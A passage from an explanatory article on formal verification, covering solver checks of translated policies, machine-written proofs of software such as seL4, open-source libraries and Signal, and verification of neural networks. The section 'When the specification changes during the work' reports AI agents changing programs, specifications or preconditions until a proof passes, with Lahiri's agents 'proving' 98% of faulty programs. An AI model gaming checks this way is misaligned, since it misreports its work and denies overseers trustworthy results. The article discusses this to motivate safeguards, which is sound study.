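It's also unclear how much the solver contributes. The unanimous judges made three times as many wrong approvals as the AWS checks, but they confirmed more than twice as many valid answers. In another experiment, giving the judges the extracted rules in place of the document cut their wrong approvals to 18, and they still confirmed 259 valid answers. Much of the AWS service's advantage therefore seems to come from approving fewer answers. Its 10 wrong approvals might come from as few as four different answers, since each ran three times. A better argument for the solver is that it returns the rules behind each verdict, so somebody can check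 them.

An and colleagues say that an unconfirmed answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged "valid" from 9% to 46%. This figure doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were right, and retries give the checker more chances to approve a wrong one. On ConditionalQA, ten rounds raised the share from 10.5% to 23.6%, and unanimous model judges would have rejected over two-fifths of the approved answers. Those judges also reject most valid answers, so some of the disagreement probably comes from their errors.

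Human review of the policy improved results on 62 test cases about Ryanair's refunds. The number of valid answers confirmed rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The review took several hours, and the reviewers had already used some of the tests while correcting the rules. Because the test included only 18 wrong answers, zero wrong approvals is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

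### Round-trip checking

Researchers usually have no correct formula to compare a translation with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation by translating it back and forth:

1. A model turns the English rule into a formula.
2. In a fresh session, it describes that formula in English, without seeing the original rule.
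3. In another fresh session, it turns the description into a second formula.

An SMT solver then looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, a model looks for the first step that changed the meaning and redoes that step and everything after it. The system allows up to three repairs.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law:

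| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 of 150 (45%) | 128 (85%) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 92 of 150 (61%) | 124 (83%) |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 of 77 (62%) | 66 (86%) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 51 of 76 (67%) | 60 (79%) |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating faults. It identified the first step as faulty nearly every time, mostly because the prompt instructed it to examine that step first. When Claude located the faults and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the totals rose to 136 traffic rules and 72 wildlife rules. The rules that no method could repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depended on something else. For others, the shared vocabulary lacked a necessary term.

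Two equivalent formulas can both be wrong. Suppose the shop's rule is "Refund unopened goods within 30 days", and the first formula leaves out "unopened". The English description of that formula will be something like "Refund goods within 30 days", and the second formula will match the first. Comparing them doesn't reveal the omission in step 1 because the later steps use only the first formula, not the shop's rule.

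Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat equivalence as evidence, not proof, of a good translation. They used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English description. Across all their experiments, the model classed the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence check and 29% of those that failed. Such models are unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's results. The researcher found that 13 of the 14 formulas that had passed were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed, which means most of the failures in this sample were false alarms. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

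AWS's method partly avoids the problem with "unopened" because all three models read the original text. But they can still misread it in the same way, and if the policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, all three will drop the word "fake" and still agree.

### Auditing the requirements themselves

When several translations of a requirement disagree, the requirement itself may be unclear. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use such disagreements to look for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A model translates each requirement five times, with settings that encourage variation, and a solver compares the translations.

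One of their examples gives a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C for the dialysis fluid. One formula included both limits, another excluded both, and a third excluded 33°C but included 40°C. The solver returned 33°C and 40°C as temperatures on which the formulas disagreed. The model then rewrote the requirement to state whether the limits were included.

The system flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguous. After the model rewrote them, the translations agreed for all 12. Rewriting makes the text clearer, but the model has chosen the meaning, so an engineer still needs to check it. Hall and Eiers let the user edit the final wording.

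A solver can also check whether the requirements contradict each other, whether the condition for a requirement can ever occur, whether anything could violate the requirement, and whether the others already imply it. The solver found no contradictions among the 64 requirements but flagged two as redundant.

One of the two covers what the machine must do when the fluid's electrical conductivity leaves the permitted range. Another requirement says that conductivity must stay between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre. The formulas treat that limit as a fact, so in them conductivity never leaves the range and the requirement for handling it never applies. On a real machine, a part might fail and push conductivity out of range, and deleting the "redundant" requirement would remove the response to this dangerous fault. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer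 to look at the requirements, and don't recommend automatic deletion.

They also used the formulas to correct a model's answers to 65 questions about what the machine must do in particular situations. The solver accepted 55.4% of the answers with no feedback, 80.0% when the feedback listed the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also included a specific counterexample. All three figures measure agreement with the formulas, so a wrong answer would count as correct if it matched an error in a formula.

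### Choosing which way to be wrong

A formula doesn't always have to match the English policy exactly. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), a November paper from AWS, distinguishes two uses. A company that wants to enforce a formula needs one that is sufficient, meaning anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the policy. Someone else who wants to rely on the policy needs a formula that is necessary, meaning it assumes no more than the policy guarantees.

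Suppose the shop's policy is "No automatic refunds after 30 days", and nobody knows whether to count from purchase or delivery. The till can safely enforce 30 days from purchase, because the earlier deadline satisfies the policy on either reading. The accountant, who relies on the policy, should assume only that automatic refunds stop 30 days after delivery. Neither choice requires deciding which reading is correct. But if the policy also promises refunds until the deadline, the stricter formula still protects the shop's budget but could deny a refund owed to a customer whose kettle took two weeks to arrive.

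Acar and Goldweber use the statement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" as an example. A language model generates several formulas for it, and a solver orders them from strict to lenient. One requires security certificates from both sides and a signed token with permission for payments, a more lenient one requires only the certificates, and the most lenient accepts any valid credentials. To choose one to enforce, the system starts with a strict formula that it judges sufficient and moves toward the lenient end. At each step, a language model checks whether the additional cases the next formula allows would still satisfy the statement, given the context. For example, certificates alone wouldn't be enough if the service handles card payments and must have proof of permission for each payment.

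If the model wrongly answers no, the search stops early and the company gets a formula that is stricter than necessary. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that, even if the original list of formulas is poor, the method is safe as long as the model never wrongly answers yes, but they can't prove that the model meets this condition.

In a first test, experts found all 20 of the system's choices safe. Taking the most common formula was unsafe in 25% of the same cases. Asking the same model about each formula as a whole was also unsafe in 25%, and it rejected every formula in another 30%. Breaking the decision into small steps therefore seems to help, but 20 cases are too few to establish a low error rate. In a further 152 cases, the researchers found three unsafe choices. There may have been more, because they inspected only the choices that another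 model had flagged.

### Platzer's objection

IEEE Spectrum reported in December 2026 that André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, objects that one can never be sure a system has translated English correctly. Strictly speaking, he is right, because proving that a formula means the same as an English sentence would require first expressing the sentence's meaning formally, which is another translation. Developers can reduce the risk with tests, links to the source text and human approval, but each misses some errors.

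Tests are good at exposing unintended consequences. A reviewer who sees the case "damaged, $500, refund approved" will notice the shop's problem faster than one who reads the formula. AWS offers both scenarios that a solver generates from the rules and tests that use ordinary questions and answers. The generated scenarios can contain only the variables that the translation created, so none will include a fake doctor's note. Someone who knows the subject has to write tests for what the translation might have missed.

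Linking rules to their source text makes some errors easier to find. AWS produces a "fidelity report" that connects each rule and variable to statements in the original document and scores the translation for coverage and accuracy. A reviewer can quickly spot a wrong number and can look for omissions among the sentences with no rule attached. The report helps less with the park's tax, because the rule would link to the correct sentence and the problem is what that sentence means.

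The reliability of human approval depends on how well the reviewer checks the rules. At two minutes per rule, reviewing the 1,467 rules from the 274-page document would take about 49 hours, and the reviewer could still miss how the rules interact. The law students who tried to certify Catala code did badly at spotting a single reversed comparison sign.

People may do better with specific questions. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool that translates programmers' descriptions of what their code should do into logical formulas. It compares each formula's English description with the original text, clause by clause. If two plausible formulas remain, it finds a case on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen. With a fairly small model, the tool raised the share of correct translations from 75%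 to 91.6% on one set of tasks. In these experiments, however, a program that knew the right answers took the programmer's place, so the result doesn't show how well people would answer.

A company can also avoid part of Platzer's objection by deciding that the formula is its policy and rewriting the English to match. The park could declare that its tax applies to the money a visitor actually spends. This works only for rules the company has the authority to set. An insurer can't settle what a statute means by approving a translation of it, and a court might side with a customer who relied on the English version.

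The objection is strongest against the second translation, which happens every time a chatbot answers. A company can spend weeks reviewing its policy, but nobody reviews how three models interpret each customer's message. The shop can avoid this step for the price and date by taking them directly from the till, but not for the customer's claim that the kettle arrived broken.

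## Proofs about software

The solver's `unsat` result for the shop's repaired refund policy was about the formula, and didn't show that the software in the till follows it. Showing that requires a proof that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. For decades only specialists could write such proofs, and it took them years. In 2026 language models began writing millions of lines of them, so the harder problem now is making sure the proofs establish the right properties.

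### A loop and its invariant

Suppose the shop's accountant sets aside money each morning for automatic refunds. If no refund exceeds $200, the day's total can't exceed $200 times the number of refunds. Here is a function that adds up the total, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool:

```
method DayTotal(refunds: seq<int>) returns (total: int)
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |refunds| ==> refunds[k] <= 200
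  ensures total <= 200 * |refunds|
{
  total := 0;
  for i := 0 to |refunds|
    invariant total <= 200 * i
  {
    total := total + refunds[i];
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold when the function starts. Here, every refund on the list must be at most $200. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes. `|refunds|` is the length of the list.

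The loop might run three times or three million times, so a proof can't follow each round separately. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. Here the invariant is that after i refunds the total is at most 200 × i. Dafny checks three things:

- **Before the first round**, i and the total are both 0, and 0 ≤ 200 × 0.
- **In each round**, if the total was at most 200 × i, adding a refund of at most 200 makes it at most 200 × (i + 1).
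- **After the last round**, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant gives the postcondition.

Dafny sends each check to an SMT solver as the same kind of query used for the refund policy, and accepts the step if the solver returns `unsat`.

Finding a good invariant takes skill, because a true statement can be too weak to prove that it will still hold after the next round of the loop. On a day with ten refunds, the total never exceeds $2,000, but Dafny would reject that postcondition as the invariant even though the program is correct. If the total so far is only known to be at most $2,000, one more refund could bring it to $2,200.

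A failed proof therefore isn't evidence of a bug. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026), Dafny rejects a program only when it can prove that the program breaks its specification on a particular input. Tools like Dafny have stayed out of ordinary use because most developers have never learned to write invariants. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model suggests the invariants.

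### Why nobody has to read the proof

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle go further than Dafny and record every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Written out, the middle check above looks roughly like this:

```
1. total <= 200*i                  assumed
2. r <= 200                        precondition
3. total + r <= 200*i + 200        from 1 and 2
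4. 200*i + 200 = 200*(i + 1)       algebra
5. total + r <= 200*(i + 1)        from 3 and 4
```

If the author had written "total + r <= 200*i" in line 3, the kernel would have rejected it, because it doesn't follow from lines 1 and 2. The kernel would do the same whether the author was a professor, a careless student or a language model. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense"; the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

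The proof also needn't be readable. zkSecurity describes a specification followed by 20 lines of "cryptic code" that are there only for Lean's kernel to check. A reader can learn what the theorem means from the specification and rerun the kernel to confirm that the proof is valid. Developers keep kernels small because a bug in one could let an invalid proof through. A reader who doubts the kernel can also use a checker that somebody else wrote.

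### Twenty years of work on seL4

The usual benchmark for a large program proof is seL4, an operating system kernel. This sort of kernel is the core program that shares out a computer's processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). Its developers wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then proved in Isabelle/HOL that the C code meets that specification.

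*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 lines for each line of C. The survey gives 22 person-years. The developers thought that, with the experience they had gained, a similar project might take eight person-years. That was still double their estimate for a comparable kernel without proofs, according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015). *It's Time* (2016) notes that the maintainers have committed to re-verifying every change to the main version, so the work continues after the first proof.

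The first seL4 proof, from 2009, connected the specification to the C code. It assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Later work, recounted in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), extended the proof to the compiled program and added theorems about access control and the flow of information between programs. This removed the need to trust the compiler but not the processor. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, make processors leak secrets through small differences in timing, which seL4's theorems don't cover.

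The theorems also apply only to the kernel. seL4 is deliberately small and leaves complicated jobs, including much of memory management, to programs outside it. A computer running seL4 can therefore have a faulty file system, although the kernel should stop the fault from spreading to programs it keeps separate.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced a much larger set of proofs, all by Claude. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build other software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

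Writing a specification for each library would have been slow, so the project reused existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for "fuzzing", or running software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to the library. Fuzzing shows that the program didn't crash on the inputs tried, whereas Anthropic's theorem states that it doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

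Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The proofs are about the compiled instructions, so again nobody has to trust the compiler.

Many of the libraries had bugs that made the theorem false. The OpenNET news article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including one in the XML reader libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found. Where it had to change the code before proving the theorem, the theorem applies only to the patched version, and anyone running the old version may still have the bug.

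The theorem also assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a single-threaded program with all its library code built in. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's point that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips and with a different standard C library. The proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call. The proofs are still far stronger evidence than fuzzing, especially against mistakes in a library's own logic, which usually don't depend on the chip.

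Leip's own project used Lean to prove a security property of a small x86 program, and the details show why Anthropic chose an easier target. The simple C library on RISC-V uses 14 instructions to compare two pieces of text. The common x86 library uses 316 on the processor that Leip's team chose, and it runs this routine before the main program starts. Leip's theorem assumes that exact processor, and it still holds if the program crashes during start-up.

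In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved a more demanding specification, which covers security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys still can't read old messages. The proofs cover one-to-one conversations in a small test program linked with libsignal and exclude key generation, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. They also rest on assumptions about the underlying cryptography.

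| Project | What the theorem covers | Size of the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The C code does what the specification describes | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| 123 libraries (2026) | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines | A few weeks |
| Signal (2026) | Security of one-to-one messaging in one test program | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks |

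The last column overstates the gain, because the 2026 figures are calendar time for teams with many AI agents, and because never crashing is a much weaker property than meeting a full specification. Even so, writing proofs clearly takes far less effort than it used to.

### Perfect proofs of weak specifications

The specification of `DayTotal` is too weak, and Dafny will not report this. A version that always returns 0 also meets it, because 0 is never more than 200 times the length of a list. With that version, the accountant would get a proven program that shows a refund total of 0 every day. To rule this out, the specification has to state that the total equals the sum of the refunds, which requires a definition of "sum" and a stronger invariant.

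Real specifications can have similar gaps. In early 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this, without compressing anything. lean-zip avoids this problem because it has further theorems about the compression format, but a reader who saw only the first theorem couldn't tell. That theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't cover the files an attacker would send.

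Anthropic's no-crash property is weak in the same way. An image library that turned every photograph into a grey square could pass the fuzz test unless the test also checked the output image.

One way to test whether a specification is strong enough is to check that it rejects a program with a known fault. Google DeepMind's team put two historical bugs back into test copies of the Signal program, and machine-checked proofs confirmed that each bug violated one of the security theorems. This shows that the specification excludes those two bugs, but it is much weaker evidence that the specification excludes bugs nobody has thought of.

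### When the specification changes during the work

An agent that gets stuck on a proof can change the program, the specification or the assumptions until the proof succeeds. The kernel will accept the result, since it checks only whether the final proof establishes the final theorem. Suppose the shop asks an agent to prove that its till never pays out more than $200 per refund on average, and the till sometimes pays $500 for broken goods. The easiest way to finish is to add a precondition that every refund is at most $200. `DayTotal` has this precondition, and the file wouldn't show whether the accountant had agreed to it.

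Lahiri's experiment suggests that this is a serious risk. It used 103 correct and 103 faulty short Python programs, each with a specification. When an agent could translate each program into Dafny and prove it without separate stages, it "proved" 98% of each group. Each faulty program was known to break its specification on a test input, so the agent must generally have proved something different from what Lahiri gave it.

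Lahiri's remedy is to split the work. The step that translates the program isn't given the property to be proved, so there is less opportunity to distort the translation to fit it, and the step that searches for a proof can't edit the program. With these restrictions and a strong model, the system reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. About ten verdicts were wrong despite being machine-checked, mostly because the model had got preconditions wrong.

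Honest work also requires changes to the specification, because people often discover halfway through a proof that it is false. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) let agents build proofs about another compression library over 1,595 sessions, but only humans could approve a change to the specification. AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only after Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. An organization that buys proofs should require similar controls and compare the final theorem with the one it approved.

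### A bug below the proof

Even a strong, stable specification rests on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct, without being proved, for the proof to mean what it says. The Ethereum Foundation lists what its own Lean proofs rely on:

- the official formal description of the RISC-V processor
- the tools that translate code into Lean
- the theorem statements, and any axioms (statements accepted without proof)
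- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that handles jobs such as memory, if the program runs in Lean

Axioms need particular attention when a model writes the proof, because a model that adds a false axiom can prove anything from it. Lean lets a reviewer list every axiom that a theorem uses.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The writer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack what remained. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

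The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra space for its own records. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, adding 24 makes the total wrap around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then copies the file's contents into that space and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and lean-zip's proofs couldn't have caught it because they assumed the runtime was correct.

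The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives. A tiny file whose header listed an enormous size made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. Testers had found the same pattern in 2011 in CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization steps.

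A proof can also be about a simplified model that differs from the code people run. `DayTotal` uses whole numbers of any size. If a programmer rewrote it in C and counted cents with signed 32-bit integers, the total of 107,375 refunds of $200 would exceed the largest number the variable can hold. Category Labs first proved a property of a model of its blockchain's balance checks, and later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model (*finding bugs that frontier models miss*, 2026). Without the second proof, the first would have been evidence about the design but not the software.

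Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that the phrase doesn't inspire much confidence. That seems a fair reaction to the phrase alone. But the lean-zip test is also good evidence for proofs, since 105 million attempts turned up nothing in the code the proofs covered. A buyer should ask for the theorem and a list of its assumptions.

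### The work left for people

Even when proofs take little human effort to write, people still have to check the specification and the trusted base. For Signal, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof on top of 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor, a ratio of 250 to 1. At 100 lines an hour, reading the trusted part would take 260 hours. That is a tiny fraction of the effort spent on seL4, but the reading is demanding.

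*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the lean-zip bugs and Lahiri's results support their argument. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit, which produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but add that finding them doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

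Developers can save some of this work by taking specifications from existing tests or code. Anthropic took them from fuzz tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating code from Rocq to Lean that generates the specification automatically, because the original code defines what a correct translation must do. This approach carries over any mistakes in the original, and it doesn't help with a new program, where somebody still has to decide what the program is for.

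Testing is also useful for checking the specification. OpenNET reports that, in the same project as the library proofs, Anthropic generated a new interpreter for part of Python and used the tool Verus to prove that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. A proof couldn't establish that the description was right, because CPython, the standard interpreter, is ordinary C code with no complete formal specification. Anthropic instead ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. They agreed on 99.95% of the programs, and somebody had to look into the roughly 850 disagreements and decide that they were known edge cases.

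## Proofs about neural networks and the physical world

A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it works and can turn that reason into an invariant. Nobody chose the individual weights of a trained network, so an engineer has no such reason to start from. Engineers can still prove one useful kind of statement, that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. For example, the refund shop's engineer proved that the learned model never approves more than $1,000, and the region in that proof was every possible request.

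Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed, though very long, formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

### A network small enough to check by hand

This network has one input, x, and two neurons:

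y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a whole range of values through the network instead of a single number. The first column of results below does this for the full range of x:

| Quantity | x from 0 to 1 | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 |
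|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 − x | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| ReLU(0.5 − x) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| y | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The bound of 1 on y is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.6. y could reach 1 only if both neurons output 0.5 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and 0. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes" for this reason. As with Dafny, a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false.

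One remedy is branching, or splitting the problem into cases. In the last two columns, the engineer splits the range at x = 0.5. Each half gives a y of at most 0.5, and the halves together cover every x, so y never exceeds 0.5.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output is never above the line 0.5x, and the second's is never above 0.5(1 − x). The two lines add up to 0.5 for every x because the x terms cancel. This method, called linear bound propagation, proves the limit in one pass because it keeps the bounds in terms of x. In larger networks these bounds are usually somewhat loose, so the best tools compute linear bounds, split the cases that remain unproven, compute new bounds for each part, and repeat.

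The splits make verification slow. In the example, each neuron's sum can be positive or negative over the full range of x, but splitting the range at 0.5 fixes the sign of both sums in each half. In general, if k neurons have sums that could be positive or negative, there may be 2ᵏ combinations to check. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting the inputs has the same problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces only 32 boxes, but an image has thousands of inputs. Good bounds rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network.

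### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the first large advance with the solver described in *Reluplex* (2017), which could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The solver poses the same kind of query as the refund policy example, with the network written as formulas and the property negated. Apart from the ReLUs, these formulas are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, handles them easily. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the either-or choice at each ReLU makes the number of cases grow exponentially.

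Reluplex puts off those choices by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes. In the small example, it would look for an x that makes y greater than 0.6. It might begin with x = 0 and set the first neuron's output to 0.7. Since ReLU(−0.5) is 0, it would have to correct that output and adjust the other values. It would split into cases only if such corrections didn't settle whether such an x exists. The method is sound and complete, according to *DeepSafe* (2017), but a complete method may still take too long to be practical.

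The researchers tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft.

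Researchers check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools resolved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The proofs cover only the advisory, and whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how they fly after receiving it.

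### The 2026 verification competition

Those times come from an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on networks from aviation, power systems, image recognition and other fields. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track.

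"Solved" doesn't mean that the network passed. The tool proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, so over a third of the properties it settled were false. The table gives the best tool's result on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores obey limits in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
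| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Predicted life stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region around each sentence gets one label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
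| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The last four rows concern local robustness, a property that covers one image and everything within a small distance of it. In the vision transformer test, for instance, every colour value could change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The 18 proofs about VGG16 therefore cover only a few chosen images and small changes to them. They don't establish that VGG16 labels photographs correctly, or even that it labelled those images correctly for a good reason.

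A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16 and only 123 of the 200 on the transformers. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons' signs fixed. Transformers, the type of network that language models use, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find.

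Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This would be a big advance if the proofs are correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly approved everything could also have scored 200. The organizers penalized ten of ACT's answers on two other benchmarks because they were either wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

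A verifier is a program that can have bugs, so people who rely on its proofs are also trusting the verifier. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had one penalized answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that produces it. A false proof could go unnoticed if no tool found a counterexample, so two benchmarks use problems with known answers or hidden violations. Rounding is another complication, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers run the network with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

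The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8, so AI is making verifiers, as well as proofs, easier to write. The hardest cases still require exponential computation, though. The benchmark's designer chose 60 image-robustness problems ranging from easy to hard, and the best tool left 22 unsolved.

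### How far this is from a large language model

VGG16 has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million. The same tools are still hard to apply to GPT-2, partly because what people would want to prove about it is harder to specify mathematically. An engineer can describe "this photograph with slightly different colours" as a range for each pixel, but there is no similarly simple region for "every way a customer might ask for a refund".

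Trying every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only feed in texts and observe the results would have to try them all in the worst case. It concludes that practical verification needs sets of texts whose structure logic can describe, such as all texts that fit a grammar.

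Most recent attempts instead concern small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the effect of such changes on GPT-2's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on other words in the text) and on its final output. The changes are only about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no text except the original, and the bounds give no guarantee about rewording. The results for the whole model also depend on an error estimate obtained by sampling and then enlarged by a safety factor, so they are good evidence but weaker than a proof. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each sample.

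Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build regions from the synonyms of each word, so the regions include rewording. They check one layer at a time because their verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, so no verifier, however fast, could prove that such a replacement never changes the prediction.

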